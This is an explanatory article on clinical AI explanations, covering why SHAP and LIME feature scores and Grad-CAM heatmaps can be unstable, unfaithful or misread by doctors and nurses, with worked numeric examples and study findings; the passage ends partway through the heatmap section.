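# Explanations of clinical AI predictions: instability, misreading by doctors and nurses, and patient safety

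## What clinical AI explanations are and why hospitals want them

Hospitals use machine-learning models to estimate which patients are likely to get worse, which scans show disease and which waiting patients need a doctor first. Many of these systems show an explanation beside each prediction, such as a coloured overlay on an X-ray, a ranked list of contributing factors or a few sentences of text. The explanation is meant to help a doctor or nurse judge the prediction rather than accept or ignore it automatically.

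An alert for a patient on a general ward might show a 60% risk of deterioration, which a model estimated from her electronic record, and list raised lactate and low blood pressure as the reasons. Lactate builds up in the blood for several reasons, including too little oxygen reaching the tissues. Most clinicians who see raised lactate with low blood pressure think of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, so the listed reasons look sensible. The nurse who opens the alert still has to work out whether the 60% is right for this patient, what to do about it and what to tell the doctor on call.

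### What the model puts out

The patient is invented, but hospitals run models much like this one. An estimated 15% of avoidable hospital deaths involve a failure to recognise or act on deterioration, according to *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*. Traditional early warning scores miss some deteriorating patients and raise so many false alarms that staff tire of them, so developers turned to machine learning for better predictions. Since 2017, hundreds of hospitals have adopted one of the resulting models, the Deterioration Index from the US health-record company Epic.

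A classification model of this kind produces a score, and the patient's label depends on which side of the hospital's threshold the score falls. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* describes one such model at Stanford Hospital, the Deterioration Index. Every 15 minutes, it turns 31 clinical measures into a score from 0 to 100 for the risk that the patient will need the rapid response team or intensive care, have a cardiac arrest or die in hospital. Patients who reach Stanford's threshold of 65 count as high risk, and the software alerts their nurse and physician. Some systems have more than two labels. The Sepsis ImmunoScore, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised, gives a probability of sepsis and one of four risk categories, according to *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration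 Better than Clinical Scores*.

Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert, so a patient who scores 60 on Epic's scale would not trigger one at Stanford but would at a hospital with a threshold of 55. An explanation normally covers why the patient scored 60 rather than 10, not where the hospital set its threshold.

If the score is a probability and the model is well calibrated, about 60 of every 100 patients with a score of 60% will deteriorate and about 40 will not. A high score for a patient who stays well is therefore not always a malfunction, which makes it hard to say at the bedside whether a prediction was wrong.

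### Four kinds of explanation output

What the clinician sees beside the prediction, the explanation output, usually takes one of four forms: feature scores, a heatmap, similar cases or text.

Feature scores, known generally as feature attribution, show how much each input raised or lowered the prediction. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which the average risk is 10% and the patient's risk is 15%. The five-point difference splits into +2 for age, +4 for blood pressure and −1 for current medication. For the ward patient, the calculation might start from an average of 10% and add 30 points for lactate, 18 for blood pressure and 2 for everything else. The screen would then show only lactate and blood pressure. SHAP and LIME are the dominant methods in healthcare. SHAP divides the difference from the average among the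 inputs, while LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's predictions for inputs close to the patient's.

Heatmaps, also called saliency maps, explain predictions about images in a similar way. A method such as Grad-CAM scores regions of the image by their importance to the prediction, and the software lays the scores over the scan as colours. If the model labels a chest X-ray "pneumonia", the radiologist might see a red patch over the lower left lung.

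A system can also retrieve earlier patients who resemble the current one and show what happened to them. This looks familiar to clinicians, who often reason from past cases, but someone has to decide what counts as similar, and two patients can have the same outcome for different reasons.

Text explanations give the reasons for a prediction in sentences. Sometimes the language model that made the prediction also writes the explanation. In other systems, a separate attribution method computes the scores and a language model describes them in words. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) examines this second kind of system, where errors can arise in both the scores and the description.

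Some systems also give a certainty rating for the prediction, or a counterfactual, which is the smallest change to the patient's data that would have changed the prediction.

Most of these outputs are post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure computes after the fact for a model that wasn't designed to be readable. Other models can be inspected directly, such as a short decision tree or a logistic regression, where each input has a visible weight. (Epic's Deterioration Index is a form of logistic regression, though a proprietary one.) *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) points out that post-hoc methods appeal to developers because they leave the underlying model unchanged and so don't reduce its predictive performance. However, the separate procedure relies on its own assumptions and can go wrong even when the prediction is right.

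### Faithful, plausible, stable

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model computed, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to a clinician. The distinction comes from Jacovi and Goldberg. According to *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, they argue that only faithfulness can be assessed without human judgement. A clinician is well placed to judge plausibility but has almost no way of judging faithfulness from the screen.

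Suppose the model's score in the ward case rose mainly because staff had begun to record the patient's vital signs more often, as nurses do when they are worried. Frequent checks and raised lactate tend to occur in the same patients, so an attribution method can wrongly assign the checks' effect on the score to lactate. The screen would then show raised lactate and low blood pressure. Any intensive care doctor would find that explanation plausible, but it would misdescribe how the model reached its score.

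Even if the model did rely on lactate and blood pressure, and the explanation is therefore faithful, the nurse can still misread it. Feature scores describe associations the model has learned, but she may take lactate and blood pressure as the causes of the patient's decline and conclude that raising the blood pressure will lower the risk by 18 points. Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that a feature with a high score may be a stand-in for something nobody measured. For example, the lactate could be high because of a drug the patient is taking.

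An explanation can also be faithful to the model but look implausible. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a framework by FDA researchers, describes a hypothetical classifier that separates sick from healthy patients using patient information printed in the background of the image. A heatmap that highlighted the background would score low on plausibility but high on faithfulness. It would also be useful, because it would expose a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. But Lago and colleagues recommend that developers check plausibility before faithfulness and hold back methods that fail. In their own example, that order could lead developers to discard the explanation that shows the model is faulty.

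Stability is the degree to which an explanation stays the same when nothing clinically relevant has changed. The explanation is unstable if the ward patient's blood pressure reads 91 instead of 92 a quarter of an hour later and her risk is still 60%, but the list now begins with respiratory rate. Lago and colleagues call stability "consistency" and treat it as the first thing to test, using small disturbances found in real scans, such as noise or a slight rotation when a patient moves. A stable explanation can still be worthless, as a heatmap that always lit up the centre of the picture would be. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) makes the same point about written explanations, which can be consistent and fluent even if the stated reason didn't drive the answer.

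An artifact is a feature of an explanation that comes from the method or the display rather than from how the model used the patient's data. For example, a ward screen that always lists two reasons will list a second one even when it contributed almost nothing to the prediction. Radiologists also use the word for stray marks in an image, such as a hospital's label on an X-ray. Those marks are real inputs, and a model that relies on them has learned a shortcut.

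### What clinicians want explanations for

*What Clinicians Want* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) is an early study of what clinicians wanted from explanations of AI predictions. It is based on interviews with ten clinicians in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from emergency medicine, half of them still in training. The interviews took place before any such prediction tool was in place. The intensive care clinicians had to imagine an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they did not suspect was at risk of one. The emergency clinicians had to imagine a patient who looked generally well but whom the model ranked as high risk. In both scenarios the model and the clinician disagreed, which is when an explanation is most needed.

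One purpose of an explanation is to help the clinician catch a wrong prediction. The interviewees wanted to know which features drove the result so that they could compare it with their own judgement, particularly where the two disagreed. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies of hospital staff who had seen or used such systems. In nine of them, staff still wanted explanations so that they could check the output. For instance, dietitians using a malnutrition score looked at the contributing factors when they doubted it.

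Clinicians check the AI's reasons against what they already believe, so they are testing only whether the reasons are plausible. A wrong prediction passes this test when its reasons fit those beliefs, and a correct prediction may fail if its reasons are unfamiliar.

Clinicians also want explanations to guide their actions. Tonekaboni and colleagues concluded that an explanation should inform the next step, such as a bedside visit, another blood test or a treatment. Listing the patient's age doesn't help if the follow-up is the same at every age. Van Dort and colleagues found that clinicians wanted actionable information in eight of their 16 studies. One participant said, "What you want are modifiable things," and saw little use in a history of hypertension, which nobody could change.

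The tools are least suited to guiding treatment. Most of the models in the review were not designed for that purpose, and changing an input that a doctor can control will not necessarily change the patient's outcome. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe a model that learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of complications because patients with asthma had received more aggressive care. A faithful explanation of that model would list asthma as a factor that lowers risk, and a doctor who acted on it would withhold the care that had prevented complications.

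The third purpose of explanations is to justify a decision to patients and colleagues. The Toronto interviewees saw explainability primarily as a way to justify their own clinical decisions in the context of the model's prediction. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* notes that triage nurses also stay responsible for judging urgency and may have to defend accepting or overriding a recommendation. A clinician interviewed for Röber, Goedhart and Birbil's *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) wondered how anyone could be comfortable taking responsibility for a decision "when it's not your own thought". Unfaithful explanations are most awkward when used for this purpose, because they give clinicians a respectable reason for the prediction that isn't what produced it.

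Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) report the interviews closest to the ward case in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*. In 2024 they showed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units a prototype that predicts deterioration up to eight hours ahead and lists the three main factors behind each alert. Twelve of the 14 said that explanations should prompt staff to review the patient, and that staff should weigh them alongside everything else they know about the patient. Participants preferred trends in vital signs to facts such as length of stay, which they already knew. They expected explanations to matter most to junior staff and when a tool was new, and less once staff trusted it. Six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and one senior nurse said she would take an alert seriously even if the explanation was "not that great".

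That last view partly matches what the Toronto clinicians said in 2019, that their continued use of a tool would depend on whether it kept being right about their own patients. But every alert in the Australian scenarios was correct, so the participants never had to use an explanation to catch a false one. The Toronto group was also small, and most of its members already knew machine learning well. Interviews like these are good evidence of what clinicians hope for, but they cannot show whether an explanation does any of the three jobs.

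### Where an explanation can fail

Between the model and the patient an explanation passes through four steps, and it can fail at any of them.

The method that computes the explanation may attribute the prediction to the wrong inputs, or to different inputs each time it runs. For the ward patient, it lists lactate instead of the frequent checks. The screen may then distort a sound explanation through rounding and the choice of colours. Because it shows only two of the 31 factors, it may also omit one that lowered the risk. The nurse reading it may mistake an association for a cause, or take familiar reasons as proof that the 60% is right. Even if she understands the explanation, she may make a bad decision, such as waiting for a second lactate result when the patient already looks grey.

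Failures at different steps need different fixes. A nurse who reads scores as causes may still do so after the attribution method improves, and training her won't correct scores that were already wrong. Not every failure reaches the patient. If a nurse distrusts the list and takes the blood pressure herself at the bedside, the explanation's errors do no harm, but she loses the time it was meant to save.

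## Why feature scores for the same patient can change

Feature scores can change between two runs even when the patient, the model and the prediction stay the same. Part of the change is noise in the calculation, and the rest comes from choices developers make when they set up the method, such as which patients to compare this one with. Two sets of scores that differ because of these choices can both be correct. A nurse reading the screen can't tell whether noise or a developer's choice caused the change.

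To illustrate the difference, suppose the model for the ward patient with a 60% risk has only two inputs, lactate and blood pressure. It predicts a 10% risk for patients with neither abnormality, 30% for those with raised lactate only, 20% for those with low blood pressure only and 60% for those with both. Raised lactate alone adds 20 percentage points and low blood pressure alone adds 10, but together they add 50. A method that gives each input a single score needs a rule for dividing the extra 20 points between them.

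### How SHAP calculates a score

SHAP uses a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the inputs are the players, and the payoff is the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction for a reference group, which programmers call the background data.

For example, a reference group of patients with neither abnormality might have a risk of 10%. The software switches one input at a time from the reference value to the patient's value and records how much the prediction changes. The result depends on which input it switches first, so SHAP averages over every possible order.

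| Order | Points for lactate | Points for blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 20 (from 10% to 30%) | 30 (from 30% to 60%) |
| Blood pressure first | 40 (from 20% to 60%) | 10 (from 10% to 20%) |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

The two averages add up to the 50 points between 10% and 60%. For a model with $d$ inputs, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, give the score of input $i$ as

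$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq [d] \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

Here $S$ is any group of inputs that excludes $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's average prediction when the inputs in $S$ have the patient's values and the others have values from the reference patients. The bracket is the change in this average when $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction is the share of possible orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. With two inputs, the fraction is always one half, as in the table.

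The number of groups doubles with every extra input. Two inputs make four groups, but the 31 measures in Stanford's model would make more than two billion. General-purpose SHAP software therefore limits how many times it runs the model. According to *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, SHAP gives the same scores every time for the same model and patient if the number of groups is within that limit. Above the limit, the software uses a random selection of groups, and the scores become estimates.

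### How LIME calculates a score

To build its simple model, the LIME software makes many altered copies of the patient's data, for example with normal lactate, and runs the original model on each copy. It gives more weight to copies that closely resemble her, then fits a linear model $g$ by minimising

$$\sum_z w(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2$$

where $z$ is an altered copy, $f(z)$ is the original model's prediction for it and $w(z)$ is its weight. The coefficients of $g$ are the scores.

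The two-input example has only four possible copies, including the unaltered one. If all four count equally, LIME gives lactate 30 points and blood pressure 20, the same as SHAP. If a copy with one change counts a quarter as much as the patient's own data, and a copy with two changes a sixteenth as much, lactate gets 36 and blood pressure 26. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, the scores approach 40 and 30, which is how much the predicted risk falls when only lactate or only blood pressure is corrected, respectively.

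All of that variation comes from the size of the neighbourhood, which a 2026 review, *Deep learning for cardiovascular disease*, lists among the important influences on LIME's results. The scores can also vary by chance. Real patients have too many inputs for the software to try every copy, so it picks some at random. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* warns that small changes in this sampling can produce materially different explanations from identical inputs. For that reason, it considers LIME poorly suited to high-stakes clinical decisions, and it suggests the problem may partly explain why anaesthesia researchers use SHAP more.

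### The reference group

Now suppose the developer compares the same patient with people who all have raised lactate and normal blood pressure. The starting point is 30% instead of 10%. Switching lactate to the patient's value changes nothing, because the reference patients already have raised lactate. Lactate gets 0 points and blood pressure gets 30.

The model, the patient and the 60% are the same in both calculations, and neither contains an error. The first compares her with patients who have neither abnormality, and lactate accounts for most of that difference. The second compares her with other patients who have raised lactate, so only her blood pressure sets her apart. An intensive care unit where most patients have raised lactate could easily end up close to the second comparison, while a general ward might be closer to the first. If both units show "top reasons" without naming the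 reference group, a patient who moves between them will seem to have changed.

Developers sometimes change the reference group for technical reasons. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) used records from a Boston hospital's intensive care units, where 8.8% of patients had the event the model was predicting. The study compared a reference group with that rate to one in which half the patients had the event, and recommended the balanced group. A balanced group contains many more high-risk patients, which raises the average prediction, so the feature scores for a patient with a 60% risk add up to a smaller total.

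### Random sampling

A hospital rarely uses every past patient as the reference group, because each one adds computing time. The software instead draws a sample, often of about 100 patients, and this sampling introduces random noise in the feature scores.

Suppose a quarter of the ward's past patients had raised lactate with normal blood pressure and the rest had neither abnormality. Measured against all of them, lactate and blood pressure each score 22.5 points. In a sample of 100 with 20 of the raised-lactate patients, lactate scores 24 and blood pressure 22. If the sample has 30 of them instead, lactate scores 21 and blood pressure 23, so the order on the screen reverses. About three samples in ten would have 20 or fewer of these patients, or 30 or more.

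Hwang and colleagues measured this effect by keeping the model fixed and drawing five different reference groups of 100 training patients. One of their datasets is used to predict diabetes in women of Pima heritage from eight inputs. With a neural network, the leading factor changed at least once in the five runs for 11.4% of the 79 test patients. The set of top three factors differed in 30% of comparisons between two runs. The disagreement fell to roughly zero when the researchers used all 313 training patients as the reference group, so in this dataset it was noise that more computing removed.

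Explanations were much less stable for records with many inputs. On a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 inputs, the leading factor changed for 52% to 55% of the 84 test patients, depending on the model and the sampling method. The top three factors differed in about four out of five comparisons. For this dataset, the software sampled groups of inputs as well as patients, and the experiment couldn't separate the effects of the two.

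Hwang and colleagues found that explanations generally varied more for uncertain predictions, but features could also change order when the prediction was confident (above 90% or below 10%). They also found that the usual measure of instability, the overall distance between two sets of scores, barely detected these changes. For example, if the scores of the top two features go from 24 and 22 to 21 and 23, a developer who checks only the distance will call the explanation stable, but a nurse who sees only the ranked names will see a different main reason.

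### Inputs that move together

Clinical measurements are rarely independent. Systolic and mean arterial pressure, for example, rise and fall together. This is a problem for SHAP because it has to fill in values for the inputs it doesn't hold fixed. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes the two common ways to do this. The interventional version draws the missing values from the whole reference group, whatever the patient's other values are. The observational version draws them only from patients who share the fixed values.

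As suggested earlier, the ward model might rely on how often staff record vital signs and ignore lactate. If frequent checks raise the patient's prediction 30 points above average, and the patients with frequent checks are exactly those with raised lactate, the interventional version gives the checks 30 points and lactate 0. The observational version gives them 15 each, because anyone who knows the patient's lactate can work out how often they were checked, and therefore the prediction.

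Both answers are again correct, but for different purposes. The interventional scores show which measurements the model used, while the observational scores show how much each measurement reveals about the model's prediction. A clinician who wants to catch a faulty model needs the interventional scores here.

The interventional version mixes one patient's values with another's, so it can create patients who could not exist, such as one whose mean arterial pressure is higher than her systolic pressure. The model was not trained on any patients like this, but its predictions for them still count towards the scores.

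LIME can do the same to written notes. Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, trained a language model on 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones to predict whether their hospital stay was longer than the median. They then wrote an artificial note about a woman with chest pain and used LIME to make 500 versions of it with random words deleted. The model gave 86 of them (17.2%) a probability above 0.75 for a long stay, although some versions were close to nonsense. These predictions aren't necessarily mistakes, because fragments can still contain informative words. But LIME fits its linear model to such predictions, so its scores partly reflect how the classifier handles text that no doctor would write.

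The same study looked at the ten highest-scoring words in each of 20 real summaries. Words such as "no", "and" and "Your" appeared often, along with numbers and underscores. Deleting the top one or two words usually made the model's confidence drop sharply, but deleting more after the third or fourth had little further effect, so six or more of the ten hardly mattered. Miok and colleagues also name instability between runs as a problem, but they infer this from LIME's random sampling and did not measure it.

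### Retraining and the choice of model

Hospitals retrain models as new data come in, and most training involves some randomness. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, two training runs may produce equally accurate models, one that relies on systolic pressure and another that relies on mean arterial pressure.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that under these conditions no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. When models differ in which of two inputs matters more, a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between models, and one that stays the same is wrong for some of them. A ranking can avoid this conflict by giving up completeness and leaving the two inputs unranked relative to each other. In one experiment, 50 models were trained on the same data with different random seeds, and the order of 23% of the feature pairs was unstable.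 The least stable pair reversed order about half the time.

*Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) trained many models on resampled versions of the Framingham heart-disease data and compared their SHAP rankings. Diastolic and systolic blood pressure were the two most important predictors in one model but ranked at the bottom in some others. An ensemble that averaged these models' predictions gave the most stable predictions of the methods tested, so stable risk scores can come from models that rank the predictors very differently.

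The predicted risk itself often changes too. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) repeated the training process on simulated data and on GUSTO-I, a dataset from a trial of heart-attack treatments. Individual predictions varied more with neural networks than with logistic regression, and predicted labels changed mostly near the decision threshold. For patients like these, a new explanation may accompany a new prediction, and the reasons should be expected to change with it.

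Preparing the data differently can also change feature scores. Developers of models for rare diseases often duplicate or discard records before training to balance the outcomes. *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data* cites earlier work on rule-based models in which this balancing substantially changed the feature rankings.

Whether these changes count as noise depends on if the hospital wants to understand the model or the patient's illness. A retrained model is a different model, so its feature scores can differ from the old ones and still describe it correctly. But an explanation that depends on a random seed is of very little use for understanding the patient's illness.

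### When methods disagree

Developers also have to choose an explanation method. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-one said they often saw two methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. They cared less about the exact scores than about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction.

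The researchers then compared six methods on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network that predicted defendants' risk scores, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Because the model had only seven inputs, the team could calculate the SHAP scores exactly, so sampling noise can't explain SHAP's part in the disagreement. The methods measure different things. LIME fits a line near the case, SHAP averages over groups of inputs, and some others use the gradient, which is how steeply the prediction changes when an input changes slightly.

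Krishna and colleagues also ran an online study in which 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry, compared pairs of explanations. When they saw a conflict, participants often chose a method because of its theory or because its result matched their intuition. Of the 14 participants who had met the problem in their own work, 12 (86%, the paper's best-known figure) either used arbitrary rules of thumb to resolve disagreements or didn't know how to resolve them. None of the data were medical, and the study did not set out to recruit clinicians. The paper is good evidence that methods conflict and that specialists have no agreed way to choose between them, but it doesn't show how often methods conflict on patient data.

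*Explainability in action*, a 2026 comparison on health data, used LIME and SHAP to explain the same type of model on four datasets and measured how closely the two methods' rankings of up to five top features matched. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. The average was 0.66 for early diabetes risk, 0.46 for caesarean sections, 0.16 for breast cancer and 0.08 for diabetic eye disease. Agreement also varied widely between patients in the same dataset. In the eye-disease data the standard deviation was 0.49, so the two rankings must have run in opposite directions for many patients.

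### A test on deterioration and readmission

The closest test to the ward case is an Australian study by Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023), *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*. They used mainly vital signs to predict whether an adult on a ward would trigger a deterioration alert within eight hours. They also predicted whether a child would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. For each task they trained a logistic regression, a set of boosted decision trees and a neural network, and ran each algorithm five times. They explained the trees and the network with SHAP. For the network they also used deep Taylor decomposition, which traces a prediction back through the network's layers.

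| Agreement between methods for individual patients | Deterioration | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Same top factor | 84% | 55% |
| Same top two, in any order | 20% | Under 1% |
| Same top three | Under 3% | Not reported |

Agreement on the main reason for a deterioration alert was fairly good, but it fell sharply when more reasons were compared. That matters for screens that show several reasons, like the three-factor prototype that Australian intensive care staff saw in the 2024 interviews. Complete agreement on three factors is a strict test for vital signs, though, because different measurements, such as oxygen saturation and oxygen flow, can reflect the same breathing problem. Brankovic and colleagues left out one measure of ranking agreement because their clinical adviser thought swaps between such measurements were uninformative. However, when they counted related measurements as the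 same factor, agreement on the top factor was 82%, compared with 84% under the strict match. A looser match should be at least as common as a strict one, so the exact percentages need some caution.

SHAP scores were more consistent in direction. Across the five runs with the trees and the network, the leading factor pushed the risk the same way in 99% of cases for deterioration and 97% for readmission. These figures fell to 86% and 75% for the top five factors and to 58% and 41% across all inputs, so the plus and minus signs are less reliable for factors further down the list.

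Over whole groups of patients, SHAP changed little between repeated runs of the same type of model. When the researchers switched between the trees and the neural network, SHAP's consistency was good for deterioration and moderate for readmission. Deep Taylor decomposition was the least consistent method. In the first run, Deep Taylor ranked the number of recorded vital signs first among the network's inputs, while SHAP ranked it fourth for the same network. The worry about frequent checks in the ward example is therefore realistic, but a screen that shows only two or three reasons could include them under one method and omit them under the other.

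Brankovic and colleagues also checked whether the top factor matched the measurement that later set off the alert. It did in 48% of cases for SHAP with the trees, 69% for SHAP with the network and 73% for deep Taylor decomposition. After they excluded patients whose top factor was administrative, such as length of stay, the match was 75% to 80% for all three. This is encouraging for nurses who want to know what to watch, but the test measured whether the explanation anticipated the event, not whether it was faithful to how the model made its prediction. If the trees relied on length of stay, an explanation that ranked it first was faithful but still counted as a miss. The test also covered only correct predictions, not false alarms.

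### What feature scores cannot reveal

Even after a developer has removed all the noise, named the reference group and chosen SHAP, the scores can leave basic questions about the model unanswered.

A second model could also predict a 10% risk for patients with neither abnormality and 60% for patients with both, but differ from the first by predicting 70% for patients with raised lactate only and 60% for patients with low blood pressure only. With patients who have neither abnormality as the baseline, SHAP would again give lactate 30 points and blood pressure 20, so the two screens would be identical. Yet a normal lactate would cut the patient's predicted risk from 60% to 20% in the first model and leave it at 60% in the second.

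*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general version of this. The result covers methods, such as SHAP, that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, and linear if its explanation of two models added together is the sum of their explanations. For moderately complex models, including neural networks, such methods can do no better than random guessing at certain tasks, such as working out how the model responds to small changes and finding features it shouldn't rely on.

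It therefore helps to define the question first and then test it directly on the model. Someone who wants to know the predicted risk with a normal lactate can enter a normal value and run the model again. This gives the model's exact prediction for that value, but does not show what treatment would do for the patient.

Günther and colleagues call an explanation uninformative if it tells an outsider nothing substantial about the model. To judge this, they start with all the functions that the model could be, given what the outsider knows, and keep those that make the observed prediction. They then keep only the functions that would also produce the observed explanation. If this last step leaves a set that is no less complex than before, the explanation was uninformative. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited size but informative for shallow ones. The researchers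 suspect that useful explanations for every patient are possible only if the model is already simple.

If they are right, post-hoc explanations work best for simple models, where hospitals need them least, since a clinician can read a shallow tree without SHAP. But both sets of proofs concern what could happen across a whole class of models. They don't show that the scores for a particular hospital's model are useless, and the vital-sign matches in the Australian data suggest that some explanations do carry clinical information. The proofs do rule out trusting the scores just because the method is mathematically well founded. The developer has to show that they work for this model and this question, or offer something extra. Günther and colleagues suggest disclosing how simple or robust the model is, or guaranteeing that the explanation also holds for patients with slightly different values.

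### What the remedies fix

The easiest remedy is to fix the random seed, so that the software draws the same reference patients every time. The same record should then produce the same list. Consecutive alerts also become easier to compare, because a new order is more likely to reflect a change in the patient. But a fixed seed repeats a single draw, even if that draw was unrepresentative. If the draw put blood pressure ahead of lactate by chance, the screen will show that order every time. The seed may also not control every random step. Hwang and colleagues found that in one common SHAP setting it had no effect on the random choice of groups.

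Larger samples reduce the noise. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) calculated SHAP scores for intensive care patients against 100, 500 and 1,000 reference patients. Between the smallest and largest samples, the total variance fell from 271 to 24 for systolic pressure and from 22.6 to 3.1 for lactate, which means the typical fluctuation shrank to about a third of its size in both cases. Larger samples also take more computing time. In one of Hwang and colleagues' experiments, explaining predictions for 9,000 loan applicants with only 100 reference cases took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per applicant. When two factors are truly tied, more sampling narrows the gap between their scores, but their order is still random.

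Some developers save time by replacing the reference patients with a small set of typical ones chosen by a clustering program. The scores then barely change between runs, but Hwang and colleagues found that, on a large credit dataset, the top three factors differed from those for the full reference group in 78% to 90% of comparisons.

Stating the reference group takes almost no effort. A label such as "Compared with other patients on this ward" would let a nurse see why lactate scored 0. The label doesn't reduce sampling noise or separate inputs that move together, and she may not care about that comparison. She also has to notice the label, and clinicians misread even well-labelled charts.

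Instead of one score, the screen could show the range of scores over several runs, or mark the factors that stay near the top. Hwang and colleagues did this for a loan applicant with a 94% predicted risk of default. No factor was in the top three in at least four of the five runs, and one ranged from second place to eleventh. An accurate screen would have shown no main reason for the prediction, which is useful to know but hard to act on.

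An interval reflects only what the developer varied between runs. If the runs differ only in their random samples, the range leaves out any variation from retraining. Averaging over many models addresses that, and *The Attribution Impossibility* found on synthetic data that about 25 models were enough to reduce the variation to around 1%. But the average describes all those models together, and the patient's risk usually comes from just one. An interval also doesn't show whether the reference group was a poor choice. The ward patient's lactate score could have a narrow range around 30 with one reference group and a narrow range around 0 with another.

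## Why heatmaps on medical images can change

Grad-CAM, one of the most common methods of making heatmaps, involves no random sampling, so a hospital that runs the same model on the same chest X-ray twice should get the same map both times. This isn't guaranteed with SHAP or LIME. The map changes when the image, the model, the method or the colour settings change. Some of these changes reveal something about the model and others are artifacts, but a radiologist who sees that a patch of colour has moved can't tell which kind of change it is.

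### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

An image classifier passes an X-ray through many layers. Each layer produces feature maps, which are grids of numbers showing where a learned pattern appears in the image and how strongly. Later layers respond to more complex patterns but have coarser grids. Grad-CAM normally uses the last layer that still has a grid.

It starts by working out how much each feature map matters for a label such as "pneumonia". For every cell it computes the gradient, which is how much the pneumonia score would rise if the number in that cell rose slightly. The average gradient over all the cells becomes the feature map's weight. Grad-CAM then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results together cell by cell and replaces negative totals with zero. da Silva (2026), in *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*,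 gives the calculation, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Bigr)$$

Here $y$ is the score for the label, $A^k_{ij}$ is the number in row $i$ and column $j$ of feature map $k$, and $Z$ is the number of cells. $\alpha_k$ is the weight of feature map $k$, and $L_{ij}$ is the heatmap's value in row $i$ and column $j$.

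Suppose a network has only two feature maps. One responds to hazy patches and has a weight of 0.5, and the other responds to sharp rib edges and has a weight of −0.3. A cell over the lower left lung has a value of 4 for haze and 1 for rib edges, so its total is 0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.7. A cell over clear lung has 0 for haze and 3 for rib edges, so its total is −0.9. The heatmap method sets this negative total to zero and shows no colour there. A radiologist therefore can't tell whether that cell had no effect on the prediction or counted against pneumonia.

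Averaging the gradients can also lose information. If haze raises the score in one half of the image and lowers it equally in the other half, the gradients average to zero, so haze gets no weight and doesn't appear on the heatmap, even though the model depends on it. This doesn't happen in networks whose final step treats all the cells of a feature map alike, because the gradient is the same in every cell.

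Two variants use the gradients differently. Grad-CAM++ gives some cells more weight in the average, based on how the gradients change. LayerCAM skips the average and multiplies each cell by its own gradient.

### A 14 by 14 grid on a chest X-ray

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared heatmaps with outlines drawn by radiologists. According to the technology news site The Decoder, these heatmaps had only 14 by 14 cells, and the software stretched them over X-rays of typically 2,000 by 2,000 pixels. Each cell therefore covered more than 20,000 pixels. If such an X-ray shows a 35 cm width of the patient, each cell is 2.5 cm wide. A round nodule 1 cm across would fill about an eighth of a cell, and the heatmap could not show where in the cell it was.

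Enlarging the map hides how coarse it is. *CheXpert* (2019), which introduced a large public collection of chest X-rays, enlarges its Grad-CAM maps to the size of the X-ray and lays them on top, as is usual. A common technique, bilinear interpolation, places each cell's value at its centre and changes the values gradually between centres, producing a smooth patch that seems to follow the anatomy. The patch's brightest point can only be at the centre of a cell, so it can be almost 1.8 cm from a nodule in the cell's corner. If the patient stands slightly further to one side for the next X-ray, the nodule may cross into the neighbouring cell and the brightest point may jump by 2.5 cm.

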